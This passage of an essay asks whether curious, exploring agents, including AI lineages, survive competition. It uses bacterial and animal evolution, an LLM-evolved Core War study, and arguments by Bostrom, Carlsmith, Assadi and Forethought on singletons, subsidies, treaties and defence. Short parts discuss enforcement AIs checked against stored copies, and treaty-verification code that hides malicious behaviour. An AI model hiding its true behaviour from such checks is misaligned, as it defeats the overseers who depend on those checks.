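The liquid in Lenski's flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that no population could use the citrate for more than 30,000 generations, or at least twelve years of daily transfers, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500, bacteria that could use it had evolved in one population, which then grew larger and more diverse.

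Citrate is like the untested deposit in the previous section, a rich resource close to agents that are busy with a known one. The bacteria could not search for it and could use it only after a lucky series of mutations. Later experiments showed that the first step would have given even the ancestor a slight advantage, but in the early populations, mutations with larger advantages outcompeted it. Strong competition for small, immediate gains therefore delayed the discovery of a much larger one.

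This is good evidence that exploring can be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that selection favours agents that explore for pleasure. The recipe never changed, so an agent that could test each ingredient once would have found the citrate in the first week.

The populations also became more varied than expected for bacteria growing on a single sugar in a well-stirred flask. In one population, some bacteria formed large colonies on a plate and others formed small ones. According to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, the two types have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. Both kept evolving, but no third type arose that could replace them.

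Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations in Lenski's experiment every 500 generations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, which reanalyses data from the experiment, notes that separate lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations in some populations while new mutations kept spreading within each lineage. Frequency-dependent selection can explain this coexistence in at least one population.

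Nobody imposed this variety, so it supports Millidge's argument that competition need not end with one winner. But in another of the twelve populations, two lineages coexisted for more than 6,000 generations before one drove the other extinct. The lineages that did last used the resources in the same flask in different ways, and a bacterium that wasted a tenth of its glucose would have gained nothing from being different.

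### Animals at a moving frontier

Hanson's model of colonisation predicts that the edge of a spreading population will fill with its fastest travellers. Australia's cane toads, which have been spreading since people released them in Queensland in the 1930s, fit this prediction well. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips and colleagues, 2006) reported that toads at the front had longer legs than those in areas settled long before. Longer-legged toads also arrived first, and the front had sped up over the decades. Later work found that many large toads near the front had arthritis of the spine, apparently because they travelled so fast.

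The toads show that a frontier can favour speed at the expense of health, but not whether it favours or removes curiosity. A study of house sparrows in Kenya comes closer to testing that. The birds arrived in the port of Mombasa around 1950 and spread inland. Liebl and Martin (2012), in *Exploratory behaviour and stressor hyper-responsiveness facilitate range expansion of an introduced songbird*, tested birds from several places along the route and found that those further from Mombasa explored more.

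The sparrows are the closest of these cases to evidence that a frontier can reward exploring. A bird that reaches a strange town has to find food and nesting sites, so exploring is likely to be useful. Hanson's colonists would need to explore less because their technology is already finished.

The comparison has limits even for sparrows. The more exploratory birds may have been the ones that left, which would make them more common at the edge even if they had no more offspring than other birds. Birds might also explore more because they grew up in a newly settled place. Behavioural tests cannot show whether a bird explores for its own sake, as many animals seem to, or what it would do once exploring stopped being useful. If exploring is useful only at the edge, the trait may fade as the edge moves on.

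### Programs evolved with a language model

Experiments on AI systems are newer and more artificial. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve programs for the 1984 game Core War. The programs, called warriors, try to make each other crash. They share one block of memory that holds both code and data, so a warrior can destroy a rival by overwriting its instructions.

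Ray had avoided languages like the one used in Core War because almost any random change breaks a program written in them. Kumar and colleagues dealt with this problem by having the language model write new warriors and suggest changes to existing ones. Selection therefore acted on informed guesses instead of random errors, as it probably would if AI agents redesigned themselves.

Each run began with one human-written warrior. In the first round, the system searched for a warrior that could defeat it, and in every later round it searched for one that did well against all the previous winners together. Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used in training.

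Over the rounds, the winners defeated or tied with more of these unfamiliar opponents. Winners from separate runs also came to perform more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and detectable only in statistics from many runs. If the trend continued, the warriors would need an exponentially growing number of rounds to converge completely.

Some of the variety came from the system's design. Within each round, the system sorted warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used. A new warrior competed only with the one already in its square, so an unusual warrior could survive even if it was worse than most others. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

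The grid protected poor performers because some of them later led to good ones. A lineage of AI agents might keep unpromising variants for the same reason. This would be instrumental exploration, and none of the agents would need to be curious. It would protect a taste for novelty only if the designers happened to sort agents by something related to that taste. Once the variants stopped leading to improvements, the lineage would have no reason to keep them.

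Carlsmith suggests that strategies which beat each other in a circle could keep a population changing. In the experiment, such circles were common when each new warrior had to defeat only the latest winner, but there were 77 per cent fewer when it had to defeat all the earlier winners. Agents that remember old strategies may therefore settle into general-purpose ones and then have less need to keep learning about their rivals.

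The experiment is a poor model of multipolar expansion in other ways. The warriors did not gather resources or start lineages of their own, and the earlier winners never changed in response to new ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as a next step, letting many agents evolve together.

The system selected warriors by how they fared in battle, and very different programs could fare about equally well. This result is the most relevant to an agent's motives, because AI agents could likewise differ in what they want as long as they compete equally well. Like the bacteria's unused abilities, a wish to explore that used no resources would last only as long as each generation passed it on intact.

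## Rules and conditions that could protect curious agents

In Ray's Tierra, the rule for allocating processor time decided whether long or short programs did well. Bostrom proposed that a society could set its own rules with such effects in mind. If open competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake, he suggested that the society should change what it rewards until these agents are the fittest in at least one niche.

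Bostrom also considered preventing competitors of curious agents from arising at all. Error correction during copying would stop random mutations, but agents also change as they learn, and some founders would want to multiply from the start. Those founders would have to be removed from the population, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to do this. He still saw preventive measures, such as a law against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values, as a useful supplement.

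Such a law would need vigilant enforcement. Suppose the population has stopped growing, and one outlawed agent in a billion escapes notice and competes 10 per cent more effectively than the rest. In the turnover model, its descendants are as numerous as all the other agents combined after about 207 turnovers. If software agents turn over once a day, that takes about seven months.

### Taxes and subsidies

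A society could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental abilities, but this would be very wasteful because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Uploads would then still hire outside modules for the tasks where outsourcing saves the most, and do the rest themselves.

He gave no tax rate, but the doubling model can supply one. Suppose curiosity slows growth by a fraction c. The society takes a fraction τ of the growth of incurious agents and divides it among the curious ones. Both types then grow equally fast when the curious agents' share of all resources is

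p = τ / c

Each curious agent receives a larger subsidy when their share falls below this level and a smaller one when it rises above it, so they gain ground in the first case and lose it in the second. The society gives up a fraction τ of its growth, which puts it at a disadvantage if it has a rival that levies no such tax.

| Tax on incurious agents' growth | Curious share if curiosity costs 1% of growth | Curious share if it costs 10% | Part of its starting odds the society keeps against an untaxed rival, from one star to 10²⁰ |
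|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% | 0.79 |
| 1% | nearly all | 10% | 0.63 |

A small tax can therefore keep a curious minority going indefinitely if the society can tell who is curious. If officials paid for every survey of a useless moon, agents would survey moons for the money, and selection would favour whoever met the requirements at the lowest cost. Exploration would survive as paid work, but curiosity for its own sake would lose its protection. To protect the motive, officials would have to pay for it directly, which means inspecting minds closely enough to recognise it. Bostrom suggested subsidising both eudaemonic activities and eudaemonic kinds of mind, and the second subsidy comes closer to rewarding the motive.

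Bostrom worried only about agents that reduce how much eudaemonic agents can earn in total, so he didn't want to reshape every niche. Many agents without conscious lives would be harmless, and some would be useful, as other species are to us. If unconscious robots doubled a society's total wealth while the eudaemonic share fell from 50 to 30 per cent, the eudaemonic agents would still be a fifth richer.

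### Why a market may not be enough

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that private funding from those who value curious minds could replace a subsidy. First, property rights may fail. Second, even perfect enforcement would not cover the cosmic commons, where nobody has any rights to enforce yet. Third, eudaemonic agents or their offspring may come to want other things.

His remaining reason is free-riding. Suppose a million agents want curious minds to exist in the far future, and each unit of wealth anyone spends on this is worth a thousandth of a unit to every agent. Spending one unit creates a thousand units of total benefit, but the agent that spends it gets back only a thousandth of a unit. So all of them keep their money, and the curious minds disappear although every agent wanted them to last.

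Police could reduce theft, and checks on copying and self-modification could reduce drift. Preventing free-riding requires compulsory contributions, which a government can collect only from agents within its reach.

### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could do it

A country that taxes its most productive agents to support others will grow more slowly than a country that doesn't. Bostrom concluded that selection would then act on the competing powers themselves. In the long run, the protective powers would shrink, die out or abandon their policies. Only a singleton, a single power governing the whole world, would have no rivals.

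How soon this matters depends on the setting. A society with a 0.1 per cent tax keeps 95 per cent of its starting odds while it and its rival settle the stars, and that loss seems too small to justify abolishing independent countries. But if the two then compete repeatedly for the same star systems, the society keeps about 37 per cent of its odds after 1,000 turnovers and almost nothing after 10,000. Bostrom noted that the long run could be quite short for uploads because they reproduce so fast.

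Bostrom also considered what would happen if nobody built a singleton and a general war broke out. Eudaemonic agents would not necessarily have to fight everyone else, because they could ally with some non-eudaemonic agents. Advanced minds might be able to scan one another and bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could then trade their support for a guarantee of safety that the winning coalition could never break. That coalition would itself be a singleton, but it would form only after a great deal of destruction, so Bostrom thought it better to create one directly.

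A singleton would still have to enforce its laws over cosmic distances. He suggested giving every colonist a basic desire to obey them and legally requiring its descendants to share that desire. The required checks would become stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection would keep falling towards zero. A singleton could also delay settling space until it had the technology to enforce its laws over such distances.

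Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, describes a more concrete mechanism. A dominant power trains an AI to understand a constitution, makes enforcing it the AI's goal and gives the AI control of the police and army. The power stores copies of the AI in many places and reloads the original to check whether later versions, which have learned new things, still apply the constitution as intended. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's military AIs were built to do.

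### The price of central control

A power strong enough to restrain locusts could restrain anyone. Carlsmith wrote that it might forbid the creation of agents with certain values and limit space settlement, reproduction, technology and military strength. He compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Carlsmith doubted that such control is possible. The regime would have to foresee threats, restrain selection at many levels at once, and keep its own values from drifting without forbidding all change. He also warned that people who ask for more control tend to imagine the version they prefer and may get another. The result could be totalitarian, incompetent or monotonous, with rulers who crush newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. It could also end growth, discovery and experiment.

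A global tyranny might also last longer than any before it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes Caplan's argument that a world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even suit it. Rulers can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than they can work out which changes threaten them. Assadi also cites Hanson's suggestion that governments may decay with age, as organisms and software do, and that a world government would have no competitors to keep it effective.

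Technology could also remove safeguards against autocracy. Forethought points out that rulers who can design the next generation could make citizens who sincerely support them, and would then not need to watch anyone. *How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies, and recommends preventing any one country from becoming dominant.

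Rulers could threaten curiosity without being cruel. If the law forbids building new kinds of minds, an agent that wants to know what one would be like can hardly find out. Bostrom thought that preventing every harmful variant might require a static society, with no individual experiments, enhancement or social reorganisation, and he found such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Agents in it might stay curious but be allowed to investigate very little.

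His answer was that a singleton need not forbid novelty, because it could let experiments run and step in if one turned out badly. This works if officials can notice the harm and undo it, but not for a self-copying probe that has already left at 99 per cent of the speed of light. A message sent a year after the launch would take 99 years to catch up, and the probe might have landed by then. A singleton could therefore be strict about launches and fairly relaxed about experiments it can contain. The study of mathematics or distant moons would need hardly any restriction.

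A real regime might not draw the line there, because it would lack one of the usual reasons to explore. Competition selects against exploring for its own sake but favours exploring that produces better engines or defences. A singleton removes both pressures, so the amount of exploring depends on what its rulers or its constitution value. A ruler who cared mostly about stability could suppress more curiosity than competition would have.

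### Agreements between equals

Assadi discusses three conditions under which competition need not decide the future. A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among independent powers could do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. If none of these conditions holds, competition could lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an *evolutionary future*. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

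An evolutionary future need not be bad, and curious agents might even thrive in one. If it is inevitable whenever all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If a world government has a 30 per cent chance, strong coordination has a 30 per cent chance failing that, and defence has an 80 per cent chance failing both, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 10 per cent. Lowering the chance of defence to 50 per cent raises the result to about 25 per cent. The chance that competition continues could be higher, since a world government might allow it or collapse. Assadi notes that a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time that Earth stays habitable.

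Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed on a scheme to prevent overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them, and each boat moved to the next spot every day. The fishers watched one another and needed no outside authority.

Two lineages could make a similar pact to spend 1 per cent of their growth on exploring, so that neither lost ground to the other. A lineage that cheated would be only about 7 per cent ahead after ten doublings, so its partner would have time to respond if it could see the cheating. A locust that likes expansion for its own sake would have no reason to join.

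One suggestion for making such pacts easier to enforce is that rivals jointly build "treaty bots", machines that punish whoever breaks an agreement. Assadi uses the 2015 Underhanded C Contest to show why trusting them could be unwise. The contest rewards innocent-looking programs that hide malicious code, and that year it asked for software to verify that a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The winning entry passed inspection but changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material counted as a warhead. Assadi also doubts that advanced AIs could prove their intentions by sharing their code, because if they resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code about as well as we understand our brains.

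Distance also makes enforcement harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives an example in which Andy cheats on a bargain with Earl, who keeps his own side for two million years before he stops. By then, Andy has gained a great deal. Warning Andy's other trading partners could take even longer.

### When holding is cheaper than seizing

Defence dominance would remove much of the need for both governments and treaties. Suppose an attacker must spend k times as much as the defender to capture a star system. If the defender spends more than 1/k of the system's value on defence, an attacker would have to spend more than it could gain.

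- With k at 2, the defender must spend half of everything it has.
- With k at 100, it must spend 1 per cent.
- With k at 1,000, it must spend 0.1 per cent.

Agents can explore with whatever resources they don't need for defence. A lineage could spend a tenth of its resources on curiosity forever and still be too hard to conquer if defending took far fewer resources than attacking. If attack and defence took equal resources, any agent that explored instead of arming would become a target.

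Bostrom's argument for a singleton depends on rival powers being able to overrun protective ones or starve them of resources. Behind strong defences, a small protective power can keep everything it has even if its rivals outgrow it forever. But its citizens still compete with each other, so it needs its own taxes or bans to keep its curious members from disappearing.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will be dominant in space at perhaps 80 per cent and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. This is right if locusts destroy everything when attack wins and nothing when defence wins. But even when defence wins, locusts would keep whatever they reached first. If they claimed a tenth of the stars that way, the expected loss would be 28 per cent.

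The commenter said that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect a system with a small part of its resources unless an attacker uses far more. An attacker must also speed up its weapons and, to occupy the system, slow them down again, while the defender can draw on a star and several planets.

Some considerations favor the attacker. A missile launched from 100 light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light arrives only about a year after the light from its launch, so the defender gets little warning. The commenter conceded that the most efficient structures, such as huge solar arrays, may be too slow to dodge. A defender that switched to smaller, more mobile machines would give up much of its energy. An attacker might also set off destructive chain reactions, for example by making stars explode.

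The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The same commenter guessed, from talking to well-informed people, that there is a chance of around 40 per cent that agents could cause it. The 80 per cent estimate excludes vacuum decay because nobody would gain resources from it. Defences around a star would not stop it, and a curious physicist might set it off by accident. If vacuum decay is possible, even a very tolerant civilisation would have a reason to police certain experiments everywhere.

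Defensive advantages can also end. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships able to reach them. Better navigation removed that protection. Space may eventually offer more permanent protection, because the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. After that, outsiders cannot attack a curious civilisation or rescue the victims of a cruel one.

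### Who gets the stars

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if defence is strong enough to stop anyone taking a settled star system by force, the first owners could keep their systems indefinitely. Some might trade or give systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. A curious lineage that received a fair share at the start could then survive without ever winning a race for territory.

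There is little agreement about how to divide anything in space. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, argue that countries are becoming less willing to regard space as a commons, which makes the idea less useful for building rules. *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, humanity will find it much harder to agree later on a weapons ban or a period of reflection. It adds that delaying settlement may require more international agreement than anyone can achieve.

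The most detailed recent plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space suggests that every probe sent to another star might have to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces property rights in the new colony. This resembles Bostrom's idea of colonists with a built-in desire to obey the law, except that under this plan the colonists could want whatever they liked.

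A nightwatchman that only protected property would not solve free-riding. Forethought lists scientific research among the public goods that a galaxy might need, and suggests that compulsory taxes could be the best way to pay for them. Such taxes would help exploration that produces something for others, but to help exploration that produces nothing, the nightwatchman would also need a definition of curiosity. That could be hard to write, since according to the supplement even superintelligent AI might need considerable reflection to say exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

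*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the plan would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent rights over the cosmos, with some people buying other people's galaxies. The objection concerns fairness among humans, but sales also matter for curiosity. An owner that spends freely on exploring may have to sell star systems to thriftier neighbours, and thousands of such sales could eliminate curious owners even where invasion could not. A rule that some minimum holding can never be sold would prevent this, though it would also stop an agent from selling a dull system to pay for a long expedition.

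### Meeting civilisations that never held back

A singleton escapes selection only while it has no outside competitors. Assadi leaves this problem aside but credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that selection returns whenever civilisations from two planets meet.

Hanson and three colleagues argued in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that such a meeting is likely. If life must pass through several very improbable steps to become like us, most advanced life should appear far in the future, around stars that burn much longer than the Sun, which would make humanity strangely early. They explained this by supposing that "grabby" civilisations expand quickly and fill the space where later ones would have arisen. We don't see these civilisations because they expand almost as fast as their light travels. By the paper's estimates, they already control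 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Any civilisation we met this way would have expanded, possibly under harsh competition. Carlsmith accepted that a restrained civilisation facing mature power-maximisers would lose to them or be drawn into a wasteful arms race. But he thought people were too confident that we will meet aliens. He found the grabby aliens argument elaborate and preferred the simpler explanation that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that aliens would eventually settle our region if all life on Earth died out.

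We would lose little territory through mild restraint, even if Hanson and his colleagues are right. Suppose our front and an alien front move towards each other at nearly equal speeds. If we slow ours by 1 per cent, we end up with about 1.5 per cent less volume. If we spend a million years thinking before expanding and meet the aliens in 200 million years, we lose less than 1 per cent. Whether we could then keep the rest depends on how strong defence turns out to be.

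Staying at home would be far more dangerous. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that friendly AIs might not settle space at all, because the companies, armies or governments controlling them might not want to or might have no mandate to. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that each grabby civilisation will eventually hold at least a hundred thousand galaxies. A civilisation with a single star could not rely on its defences against a neighbour that size, even if attackers had to use a thousand times as many resources as it did, unless the neighbour cared whether attacking was profitable.
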